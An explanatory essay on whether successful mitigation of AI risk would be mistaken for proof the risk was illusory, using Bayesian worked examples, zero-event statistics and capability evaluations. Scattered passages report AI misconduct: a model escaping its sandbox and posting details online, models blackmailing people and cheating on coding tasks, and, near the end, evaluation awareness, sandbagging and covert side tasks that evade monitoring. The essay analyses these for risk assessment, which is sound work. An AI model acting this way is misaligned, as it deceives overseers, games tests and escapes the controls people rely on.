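# Would successful mitigation of AI risk be taken as proof that the risk was illusory?

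## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

The preparedness paradox is the tendency to judge a danger small because preparation kept the damage small. For instance, people who live behind a good levee can come to think of their land as flood-free and build on it accordingly. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), the idea implies that if developers and governments prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, many people will take the absence of harm as proof that the risk was illusory. Such prevention is a form of mitigation, which means any measure that lowers the probability or the harm of a bad outcome. The absence of harm could also mean that the warning was a false alarm, and that the harm would not have occurred even without mitigation.

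Both readings appear in an exchange on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long been interested in AI risk. A short post from February 2026, *The world keeps getting saved and you don't notice*, claims that the world keeps working because people keep saving it. The author's main example is the millennium bug, a date fault that programmers fixed in the world's computers before 1 January 2000. Another is the ozone hole. The author complains that people who later call such problems overblown are looking at something that others prevented and concluding that it was never real.

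The author thinks this is already happening with AI. According to the post, some people are sure that the alignment problem (the problem of getting AI systems to want and do what humans intend) is exaggerated, because chatbots seem to care about people well enough and do not give out bomb recipes. The author credits that good behaviour to human work, and argues that the doubters have mistaken the results of a proper response for evidence that the problem was inconsequential. The post names none of these doubters, so it is better evidence of what worries people in AI safety than of what the public thinks. It also warns that if enough people decide a danger was imaginary, they may stop funding or doing the work that holds it off.

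In the comments, a sceptic asked how anyone could know that the examples were real. The sceptic granted that falling road deaths are some evidence that car-safety measures work, even if they prove nothing about a particular measure such as rumble strips. The millennium bug seemed to offer no such evidence. If a few systems had suffered big disasters, people could have used those to estimate how much the repairs had achieved everywhere else. Since nobody had a disaster, the sceptic had to consider that the problem was overblown and the effort wasteful.

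In reply, the author partly conceded the point, explaining that the post was arguing against the claim that a problem had been made up altogether. The author did not claim to know whether the response to the millennium bug was proportionate to the risk. The author called it "absolutely reasonable" to ask what would otherwise have happened, but said this was a harder question than the one the post addressed. The author thought people could answer it in principle by applying industry methods of risk assessment to past near misses, and mentioned the 2024 CrowdStrike failure, which disrupted computer systems at airlines, hospitals and other organizations.

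So two people see the same uneventful outcome and draw opposite conclusions, and neither is obviously reasoning badly. The concession in the reply matters for what follows because "there was never any danger" and "the danger was smaller than the effort spent on it" are different claims, and an uneventful outcome can tempt people towards either. The post makes a good case against the first but, by its author's own account, has little to offer against the second.

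### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Mitigation works.
2. The harm does not appear.
3. Observers do not see the mitigation.
4. Observers lower their estimate of the risk.
5. Support for mitigation falls.
6. The risk returns.

The inference from working mitigation to absent harm (steps 1 and 2) is a matter of logic, or close to it, since mitigation works fully only if it keeps the harm away. The reverse inference is not valid. Luck or a false alarm would also leave the harm absent, so its absence alone cannot show that mitigation worked or that there was nothing to mitigate. Kind's *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* gives a mirror image of the usual story. One civilisation watches for asteroids and deflects them, while another spends nothing on the problem. As long as no asteroid strikes, both judge their strategies successful. If one does strike the neglectful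 civilisation, nobody there survives to revise the judgement.

Steps 3 and 4, that observers miss the mitigation and then downgrade the risk, are claims about psychology. The LessWrong post asserts that people notice events but overlook non-events, and that they treat the world after an intervention as the baseline, but it offers no experimental evidence. *Mechanics of pandemics* describes a more concrete mechanism. When a disease is severe and hospitals have few beds, a government has to keep infections very low to prevent the hospitals from collapsing. Most people are then unlikely to know anyone who is ill. They correctly conclude from their own experience that the disease is rare, but it is rare because of the controls they are being asked to put up with.

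Another LessWrong essay, *Trust is gone AI safety needs individuals*, instead calls the preparedness paradox "almost always a communication issue". On this account, the public doesn't know how much the experts knew before the event or how much work went into avoiding the disaster. If people downgrade the risk because nobody told them about the work, telling them should help, but it may help little if they would dismiss the risk even knowing about the work. Someone who doesn't know that any mitigation took place, and sees that a predicted harm didn't happen, has some reason to trust the prediction less, so the fault lies more in what they don't know than in their inference.

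Falling support (step 5) is a claim about politics. One commenter on the original post argued that voters punish elected leaders for wasting resources on harms that never materialise, and also for choosing the wrong strategy if the harms arrive anyway. In the interview *Le devoir de mémoire*, the infection-control specialist Didier Pittet recalls that the prevailing criticism of the response to the 2009 influenza pandemic was that the authorities had overreacted, which led some people to say that they should not overreact to the next one. His recollection does not show that this lesson weakened the response to COVID-19, and he attributes the early underestimate of that disease to missing data from China.

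Whether the risk returns (step 6) depends partly on politics and partly on the kind of danger. A risk comes back only if the protection against it needs upkeep. The essay *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment* and the comments beneath it point out that the millennium bug had a definite end date and did not adapt, so no new variant undid the repairs after a bank sent its consultants home. Failing to credit the programmers afterwards may be unfair, but it does not bring the bug back. It can still do harm by making people less willing to listen to the next warning. AI looks more like a disease, because developers have to protect each new model afresh and people who want to misuse a model keep looking for ways around the protection.

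### Three forms of the argument in AI

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could do something that would enable serious harm, such as helping to make a weapon or breaking into computer networks. A safeguard is a specific measure that stops a system from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or a limit on who may use the model. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets out which safeguards are required at each level of dangerous capability. The developer runs the evaluations, compares the results with those levels, and puts the required safeguards in place.

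Each stage of this work can end in nothing visible, which gives the argument three forms in AI:

- An evaluation finds no dangerous capability: a developer tests whether a new model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the model fails, and commentators conclude that the fear was always fanciful.
- A safeguard works: a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb, and its users decide that chatbots were never dangerous.
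- Somebody stops an incident in time: engineers notice an AI agent leaving its test environment and shut it down before it does any damage, and the episode goes down as one in which nothing happened.

These cases do not fit the six steps equally well. An evaluation measures a model without making it safer, so a reassuring result is not successful mitigation. The result may be correct about that model, but it would be a mistake to assume it also holds for later, stronger ones. When a safeguard works, the model may still have the full capability behind the filter. When an incident is stopped, somebody knows that something happened, and the public's estimate of the risk will depend on whether that person discloses it.

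Anthropic's handling of its model Claude Mythos in April 2026 shows how little evidence outsiders may have for judging whether a risk was real. The company did not release the model generally. *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, describes how it gave a variant called Claude Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing, a consortium of dozens of organisations, to find and defend against "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's own makers do not yet know about. Fortune (2026) reports that the aim was for partners such as Microsoft and Google to identify the flaws before adversaries could. If the plan succeeds, the partners will repair the flaws, the attacks that would have exploited them will never happen, and no one will be able to list those attacks. Someone who had expected a wave of break-ins and saw none could reasonably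 wonder whether the danger had been real. The Council on Foreign Relations also reports Anthropic's disclosure that the model had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, and had posted details of the escape online. The public could weigh that incident because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

Some people doubt the warnings because of past failed predictions, not because they have overlooked a safeguard. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quotes with approval a writer named Mock, who says that the most pessimistic camp's forecasts have almost always been wrong and that the trajectory they imagined "keeps failing to materialize". Pointing to mitigation answers this complaint only where the mitigation explains why the forecast failed. A good chatbot filter doesn't explain why a forecast of how fast AI would advance, or of how politicians would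 respond to it, was wrong. On LessWrong itself, *Consider chilling out in 2028* recalls the scares that the author's parents lived through, including predictions that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s and that a population collapse would end civilisation before the new century. The essay proposes 2028 as a date for people worried about AI to pause and reconsider. Setting any such date commits them to treating a quiet period as some evidence against their fears.

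### Similar names, different ideas

The phrase "preparedness paradox" has had other meanings. In the record of a congressional hearing in July 1949, the American general Omar Bradley used it for military planners' budget problem: spending too much on readiness could bankrupt the country, but the army could not do its job without enormous spending. He was not describing how people judge a danger after it has passed. In 2017 the consultancy Roland Berger used the phrase to describe a survey in which aerospace and defence executives felt well prepared for geopolitical changes, which they could not influence, but unprepared for technological changes, which they could influence. The present meaning became common with COVID-19.

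People often confuse the argument with the prevention paradox, which the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1981) described in *Strategy of prevention*. Rose's idea is usually put in one of two ways. In *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention*, it is that most of the burden of some diseases comes from people at low or moderate risk, because there are many more of them. Moderate drinkers, for instance, account for more of the harm from alcohol than heavy drinkers do. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* quotes Rose's own wording, that a measure bringing much benefit to the population "offers little to each participating individual".

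An example with invented figures shows how the two fit together. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10 per cent risk of a disease, and another 99,000 each have a 1 per cent risk. On average, 100 people in the small group and 990 in the large group will get the disease. A treatment that halves everybody's risk will prevent 50 cases in the small group and 495 in the large one, so people at low risk get most of the benefit. But doctors must treat 200 low-risk people to prevent one case, compared with 20 high-risk people, so the treatment makes no difference to 199 of every 200 low-risk patients.

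The low-risk patient in this example is right to expect little personal gain, whereas the preparedness paradox involves misjudging the danger. Rose's paradox and the preparedness paradox can have a similar political effect, which may be why writers confuse them. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* notes that public support for a measure may be weak where many people must change their behaviour to prevent comparatively few cases. *COVID-19 – An Opportunity to Redesign Health Policy Thinking* observes that people undervalue or resent prevention because its benefits are hidden, and calls this a modern example of Rose's paradox, though hidden benefits are closer to the preparedness paradox. The public-health text *The paradox of prevention* uses almost the same phrase as Rose, but for the idea that prevention "succeeds when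 nothing happens".

Finally, a self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that prevents what it predicts. In the Bible, Jonah runs away rather than announce the destruction of Nineveh, because he fears that the inhabitants will repent and God will spare them. When he does announce it, they repent and the city survives. The term describes how a warning changes events, whereas the preparedness paradox is about how people interpret those events afterwards. Either can occur without the other. If a warning prevents a disaster and the public remembers why it acted, people can still trust whoever gave the warning. Routine maintenance can also prevent a disaster that nobody predicted, and people may then conclude that the maintenance was unnecessary.

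The philosopher of science Maarten Boudry describes an example in *Successful containment of coronavirus means we will learn less about it* (2020). On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published a report modelling the epidemic in Britain. The team projected about half a million deaths if the virus spread unchecked, and about 250,000 under the milder measures that the government then favoured. Within days the government adopted much stricter ones. When Neil Ferguson, the report's lead author, then lowered his forecast of the death toll, sceptics said he had admitted to being wrong. Ferguson replied that he had lowered it because of the new measures, and that his estimate for a Britain without controls had not changed.

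The sceptics had missed that the forecast was conditional. Boudry allows that the Imperial figures may have been wrong, through a bad assumption or an error in the model. But he argues that the actual death toll could not show this, because the figures were for how many people would die without the measures.

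## What does the absence of a catastrophe show about the risk?

Even where it cannot refute a conditional forecast, a quiet period (a stretch of time in which a feared harm does not occur, whatever the reason) is some evidence about the danger. Its strength depends on how likely the quiet would have been if the danger were real. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence comes in, makes this exact:

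P(real | quiet) = P(real) × P(quiet | real) ÷ P(quiet)

The left-hand side is the probability that the risk is real, given that the period was quiet. An observer finds it by multiplying the probability they gave the risk beforehand (the prior) by the chance of a quiet period if the risk is real, then dividing by the overall chance of a quiet period.

The arithmetic is easier with odds, and a probability of 50 per cent is odds of 1 to 1. The observer multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which here is the chance of a period without a catastrophe if the risk is real, divided by the chance of one if it is not. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, and the further the ratio falls below 1, the stronger the evidence against the risk.

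### Five quiet years

Suppose an observer thinks some AI risk is equally likely to be real or imaginary. If it is real, the chance of a disaster is 10 per cent a year without mitigation and 1 per cent a year with it. If it is imaginary, the chance is zero. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. Now suppose five years pass without a disaster.

If the danger was real and nobody took precautions, the chance of five years without a catastrophe was 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59. If the danger was imaginary, that chance was 1, so the likelihood ratio is also 0.59. The observer's belief that the risk is real should therefore fall from 50 per cent to about 37 per cent. If the danger was real and the mitigation was in place throughout, the chance of five years without a catastrophe was 0.99 to the fifth power, or 0.95, and the observer's belief should fall only to about 49 per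 cent.

In practice the observer may not know whether the mitigation works. Suppose it is equally likely to cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe to 1 per cent or to do nothing. If the danger is real, the chance of five years without a catastrophe is then the average of 0.95 and 0.59, which is 0.77, and the observer's belief that the danger is real should fall to about 44 per cent.

That 44 per cent combines two possibilities. The observer began by assigning 25 per cent to a real danger with working mitigation and 25 per cent to a real danger with useless mitigation. After five quiet years these become 27 and 17 per cent, while the probability that there was no danger rises from 50 to 56 per cent. The quiet years therefore support both the view that there was no danger and the view that mitigation worked, because they make a real danger with useless mitigation less likely.

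Over longer periods, the belief that the risk is real changes as follows:

| Quiet years | No mitigation | Even odds that mitigation works | Working mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 37% | 44% | 49% |
| 20 | 11% | 32% | 45% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 23% | 38% |

The better the mitigation, the less we can learn about the risk from a period without a catastrophe. With these figures, about 52 catastrophe-free years with mitigation provide as much evidence as five without it. Those 52 years still provide some evidence unless the mitigation is perfect, and nobody could be sure that it is.

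The observer's updated belief also barely changes the case for keeping the mitigation. At the start, the chance of a disaster in the coming year without mitigation was 5 per cent (half of 10 per cent). After five protected years, the chance would be 4.9 per cent if the mitigation were dropped and 0.5 per cent if it stayed.

### How much can five years rule out?

Bayes' rule needs a prior, and people disagree about priors. Someone who began by giving the risk 10 per cent would end the five unprotected years at about 6 per cent, far below the observer in the example. Medical statisticians have a way of setting a limit without a prior. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, considered small drug trials in which no patient suffers the side effect that doctors fear. If there were no such events in n independent trials, the upper limit on the chance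 of the event in each trial is:

upper limit = 1 − α^(1/n)

Here α is the risk of error that the statistician will accept, usually 0.05, which gives 95 per cent confidence. The formula comes from finding the highest chance of the event in each trial that would still leave a 5 per cent probability of n uneventful trials in a row.

If we treat each year as one trial, five years without a catastrophe put an upper limit of 45 per cent on the yearly chance of one, at 95 per cent confidence. That rules out a catastrophe that was more likely than not each year, but very little else. It would take 29 such years to rule out a yearly chance of 10 per cent, and 299 to rule out 1 per cent.

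For large n the limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, give the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds and sees no cardiac arrests among the first 100. The true risk could still be as high as 3 per cent. The rule works only for about 30 trials or more, as Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, also note. For five years the rule would give 60 per cent instead of 45.

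The 45 per cent is a worst case, though, and should not be read as an estimate. Quigley and colleagues suggest 2/(5n) as a best estimate after zero events, which gives 0.4 per cent for the 100 heart patients. Applied to five years, it would give 8 per cent a year, although their own examples involve many more trials.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking of drug trials how thoroughly anyone looked for harm, and how many cases they watched and for how long. The same questions apply to AI. The formula also assumes that every trial is alike. Five years with weak AI models count as five trials of weak models, and they put no limit on the risk from a much stronger one. If mitigation was in place, the limit applies to the risk that remained under mitigation and doesn't show how dangerous the same years would have been without it.

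### When nobody would survive to keep the record

Some people fear that AI could cause human extinction, which would leave nobody to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this makes history a misleading guide to such risks. They imagine a volcanic eruption that has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given million years and that humanity would have a 10 per cent chance of surviving. Anyone who looks back over that time must be a survivor, and among survivors the chance of finding an eruption in the past is 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9 per cent. Survivors who took this for the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as the eruption becomes deadlier, and for an event that would certainly kill everyone, they conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates drawn from history. They wrote mainly about natural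 hazards, such as asteroids, whose frequency scientists estimate from traces on Earth.

Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects this reasoning. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, a Martian who has studied Earth's history from safety. Unlike Jack, Jill could have discovered that humanity had died out. But both know the same facts: how many generations have lived on Earth, how many eruptions there were, and that none wiped out humanity. Thomas argues that they should reach the same estimate of the risk, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could have had different evidence.

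On his account, the figure of 5.5 correctly describes what survivors would find if the chance of an eruption were 50 per cent. That does not mean survivors who find few eruptions should believe the chance is 50 per cent, because hardly anyone survives such a chance for long. Suppose humanity has come through eleven periods with one eruption. A planet with a 50 per cent chance of an eruption in each period would survive all eleven about once in 720 attempts, while a planet with a chance of one in eleven would survive about two times in five. Survival therefore favours the lower chance by about 280 to 1. Given survival, the count of one eruption favours the higher chance, but only by about 4 to 1. Overall, the evidence favours the lower chance by about 70 to 1, so the historical frequency is a fair guide.

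Thomas's argument looks the stronger of the two, though he acknowledges that it depends on a disputed principle about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. If he is right, the figures of 37 and 49 per cent in the worked example apply to extinction as well as to lesser disasters. The dispute does not affect the case of an AI-assisted attack that killed thousands of people, because many others would survive to record it.

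A long record of survival can also help estimate one risk but not another. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used humanity's 200,000 years of existence to estimate the chance of extinction from natural causes. They found it almost certain to be below one in 14,000 a year, and thought survivorship bias unlikely to affect the result. Advanced AI systems did not exist for nearly all of that time, so the same record cannot be used to set an upper bound on the risk from AI.

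Kind compares the story of the two civilisations and the asteroids to the anthropic shadow, and concludes that neglect can look more successful from the inside than it is. If Thomas is right, the neglectful civilisation's survival is still evidence that asteroids are rare. It is stronger evidence than an equally quiet record in the prepared civilisation would be, because nobody was deflecting asteroids. But the prepared civilisation also has a list of the asteroids it deflected, which is more useful than knowing only that none has hit yet, because it shows how often they come.

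### Past fears about technology

Many sceptics point to the longer record of earlier predictions of disaster. *CSIS's AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from an American think tank, calls AI the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". Its examples include a magazine's 1964 announcement that the world had entered an age of famine, and claims in the early 1970s that the Earth, which now has eight billion people, could not support four billion. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made the same argument in the Munk Debate on AI, recalling a fear that train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour.

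The usual reply is that such lists suffer from survivorship bias. People compile them by looking for fears that came to nothing, so they leave out technologies that proved as dangerous as the critics said, such as passenger airships. Thomas illustrates the same mistake with a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This shows nothing about the diet, because he chose people who had lived to 100. If he had picked ten people at random in their youth and all of them had reached 100, he would have had good evidence.

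Some of the fears on these lists were also justified. In 1889, a New York lineman named John Feeks died in front of a crowd after touching a telegraph wire that should have carried only a low voltage. People demanded that the companies bury their lines. Fear of electricity looks foolish today partly because electricity became much safer.

The survivorship reply shows that the list is a poor sample, but not that AI is dangerous or that a fair sample would look very different. It is weaker against the narrower claim that no technology has yet destroyed civilisation, because no failures are missing from that record. If twenty technologies had each drawn serious predictions of the end of civilisation, and none had caused it, the zero-event formula would give an upper limit of 14 per cent on the chance of catastrophe from each. The record therefore could not exclude a 10 per cent chance for the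 next one. But if the true chance had been 10 per cent each time, all twenty would pass without catastrophe only about one time in eight. Such a record would be real evidence for the sceptics if AI belongs in the same class as the other technologies.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) looks for a common pattern behind predicted ends of civilisation, including nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming. It accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately. It also finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse at the start of the Industrial Revolution, and little even in the late nineteenth century beyond intellectuals' worry that coal would run out. If that history is right, people have not always expected new machines to end the world, and the record of failed predictions is shorter than it seems.

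### Can a quiet outcome ever count against the warning?

The most serious objection to the preparedness paradox is that it can protect any warning from refutation. People who warn of a disaster are right if it comes, and can say that the mitigation worked if it doesn't.

The political scientist John Mueller makes a related complaint about probabilities in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), which reviews a century of failed predictions. One was by Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, who wrote in 1979 that the world was moving towards a strategic nuclear war and that he did not believe anything could prevent it. Events could prove him wrong, and so far they have. Mueller finds today's alarmists "more cagey" because they give AI a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity in the next decade. If everyone is still here in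 ten years, he writes, they will be free to claim that they were "90 percent right".

Mueller is right that one quiet decade would barely weaken such a forecast. An observer undecided between a 10 per cent chance and no chance at all should then lower their belief in the 10 per cent only from 50 to 47 per cent. But nobody who scores forecasts would call the alarmists 90 per cent right. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. After a quiet decade, the alarmist would score 0.01 and a sceptic who had said zero would score 0. An alarmist who kept issuing such warnings would keep scoring slightly worse than the sceptic as long as no disaster came. After 29 independent warnings at 10 per cent and no disaster, it would be reasonable to reject the 10 per cent estimate.

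Mueller also quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial which argues that society "can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to" and gives the peaceful end of the Cold War as an example. If restraint prevented nuclear war, then Morgenthau was wrong to say that nothing could be done, which is a different mistake from believing in a danger that did not exist.

A forecast without a date is even harder to test. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that the blogger Scott Alexander has put the probability of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three without saying when. In the worst ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, an AI kills most of humanity in mid-2030. If that year passes without such an event, the story will have been wrong, but a defender of the undated estimate will have to concede very little.

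In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) raise the objection against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book claims that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will end up with goals alien to human ones, and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues, who work at the AI company Mechanize, argue that a theory of how training works should also make testable predictions about today's systems, and that without them it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They do not demand that Yudkowsky and Soares produce a murderous superintelligence as proof.

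Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI systems every day and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence about a system's goals, because developers trained it to behave that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might also be plotting to poison people, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

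The analogy is imperfect, because nobody has trained the colleague for months to appear generous. But there is a rule of probability that makes the general complaint precise. If observing a harm would raise an observer's belief in a risk, then failing to observe it must lower that belief, at least a little. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases of AI models blackmailing people and cheating on coding tasks as support for their theory. They cannot also treat the absence of such behaviour as irrelevant. (Barnett and colleagues think these cases support neither side's fears of alien goals, because blackmail and cheating are things that humans do.)

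The two sides disagree most about whether experience with weaker systems carries over to stronger ones. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through many intermediate stages, in which developers can find and correct problems, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares think there will be only one try, because a system capable of killing everyone leaves no chance to correct a mistake. On their view, AI would behave well before that point whether or not the danger is real, so years without a catastrophe are evidence neither for nor against their theory.

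### Observations that can tell the two apart

An averted harm is one that would have occurred without mitigation and did not occur with it. If the mitigation was very good, an averted harm and a false alarm leave almost the same quiet record, and waiting longer helps only slowly. But they lead to different expectations elsewhere:

- Some places or systems have no protection. If the danger is real, harm should be more common there than in similar places that have it. If the warning was a false alarm, there should be no difference.
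- Protection sometimes fails in part. A real danger should then do some damage, and more of it where the failure is worse.
- There may be near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but were stopped, or ended well by luck. A false alarm gives no reason to expect any.
- Testers can remove the protection under controlled conditions, for instance by running an AI model without its filters in a closed environment. If the model still cannot do the dangerous thing, the filters were not what prevented it.

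In the worked example, suppose that the mitigation works by stopping attacks and that it records each one. If the danger is real, there is a 41 per cent chance of at least one serious attack in five years. If five years pass with no disaster and no stopped attack, belief in the risk should fall to 37 per cent, just as it would have without mitigation. If the record contains even one attack that would otherwise have succeeded, the observer can be sure that the risk is real. A protected society that keeps such a record can therefore learn as much about the danger as an unprotected one, without suffering the disaster.

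Defenders of mitigation can use this evidence to answer the charge that their claim is unfalsifiable, particularly if they state in advance what they expect to find. Sceptics can also ask for it. If unprotected cases have no more incidents than protected ones, and nobody can point to a near miss or a worrying test result, the claim that mitigation prevented a disaster becomes much harder to believe.

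Each kind of observation has weaknesses. An unprotected country may be safe because its neighbours have stopped the danger at its source, just as unvaccinated people benefit when others are vaccinated. Removing a model's filters can show what the model can do, but not whether anyone would have used it to cause harm. A stopped attack might have failed anyway, and a safeguard that deters people from trying leaves no attack to record.

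## What does an evaluation that finds no dangerous capability show?

Developers can evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities before they release it, without waiting for an attack. If the evaluation finds none, that is better evidence of safety than a year without an attack, because testers have tried to get the dangerous behaviour out of the model. But the result covers only that model, on the tasks tested, with the help the testers gave it.

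### From threat model to verdict

An evaluation starts from a threat model, a description of who might use the AI to cause harm, and how. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report it published alongside Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes the two threat models the company uses for chemical and biological weapons. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new weapon. A negative result on CB-2 may therefore be correct even for a model that already has CB-1 capabilities.

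Testers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they choose a proxy task, such as answering written questions about virology or growing a harmless virus. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Such questions do not test practical laboratory work, so a high score may overstate the danger. A low score can understate it if the proxy depends on a skill that a real attacker would not need.

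Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 could run covert influence campaigns. The score fell in the range that Anthropic's rules associate with harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The targets were simulated people, and the test seemed saturated, meaning that strong models now score too near the top for it to tell them apart. Simulated people are a doubtful proxy for real ones, so the first objection is fair, but it would apply equally to a reassuring score on the same test.

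Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They rewrite the instructions, supply tools, allow more attempts, and often use a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards. Because better elicitation can raise a test score, the score is a lower bound on capability. Suppose a model solves three problems out of ten at the first attempt, and six when testers give it a search engine and ten attempts. The model could already solve six, so the first score understated its capability. A success shows that the model can do the task, unless it cheated or had seen the answers. A failure may only mean that testers didn't find the right way to elicit the capability. The lower bound applies only to the task in the test, and a real attacker may face obstacles that the test left out.

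Limited time also restricts elicitation. METR (2026) had ten working days and used five tasks to test whether Claude Opus 5.5 could greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic. It called its evaluation preliminary and said it was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic describes the external findings as consistent with its own conclusion, which is a weaker claim than saying outsiders confirmed it.

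In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a negative verdict that may depend on how well testers drew out the model's abilities. Opus 5 did marginally better than Mythos 5 on virology, so he asked why it could have lighter biology safeguards than Fable 5. He reports that Anthropic's explanation was that Opus 5 wastes effort checking its own work and overcomplicates tasks. A determined user might correct these habits with better instructions.

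Developers compare test results with a threshold, but a model that falls below it can still be dangerous. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach the CB-2 threshold, but found this much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The verdict is a judgement, and developers sometimes reach it by comparing a new model with one they have already assessed. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This approach saves work, but it carries over any mistake in the earlier assessment. By 1 September Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because newly disclosed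 incidents in its cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

A correct finding can also go out of date. According to METR, AI companies launched four new frontier models (the most advanced of their time) while one trial of AI assistance in biology was running. A model that has already been tested can become more useful to an attacker as people learn to use it or build tools on top of it.

### When the model notices the test

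An evaluation is less trustworthy if the model behaves differently when tested. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who showed Claude Sonnet 3.7 transcripts of alignment tests. The model correctly identified them as tests and often identified their precise purpose.

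*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes, a simple kind of statistical classifier, to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of six models. Given one prompt of each kind, the best probe for each model would correctly identify the test prompt more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So the models carry information about whether a prompt is a test, but this doesn't show that they act on it.

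Evaluation awareness may be increasing. hugobowne's *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that it is about 30 per cent higher in that model than in Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem for tests of a model's behaviour than for tests of its capability. A model that recognises a behaviour test can pass by behaving well until the test ends. To hide a capability, it must also fail convincingly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use. But it also rated the model among the best it had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Evaluation awareness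 is therefore a reason to trust a negative capability result somewhat less, but not to ignore it.

### Three findings that sound alike

A developer who announces that a new model is safe to release may have found any of these:

- The model lacks the dangerous capability.
- The model has the capability, but safeguards block it.
- The developer cannot rule the capability out, and applies safeguards as if it were present.

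Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research and was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated test. If Sonnet 5 does lack this capability, that remains true even if someone steals the model or bypasses its filters.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 show the difference between a blocked capability and a missing one. They have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine what it can do. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Anthropic gives vetted users Mythos 5.1 with some of those safeguards relaxed. Mythos 5.1 might therefore answer a request that Fable 5.1 refuses.

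A developer can also change what its safeguards block. In August 2026 Anthropic adjusted Fable 5's safeguards so that they blocked about 85 per cent fewer biology requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The company wanted to stop blocking harmless questions, and it continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The change did not necessarily make the model more dangerous, but it shows that whether the safeguards block a request depends on the company's current settings as well as the model.

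Claude Opus 4 is the best-documented case of a developer being unable to rule out a dangerous capability. In May 2025 Anthropic released it under the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, which was stricter than the protections on any of its earlier models. The protections included filters that monitor conversations in real time and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said at the time that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its rules required the stricter standard for any model that it could not show to be sufficiently far below the capability threshold, and it could not show this for Opus 4 because the model had clearly outperformed its predecessor on important tests.

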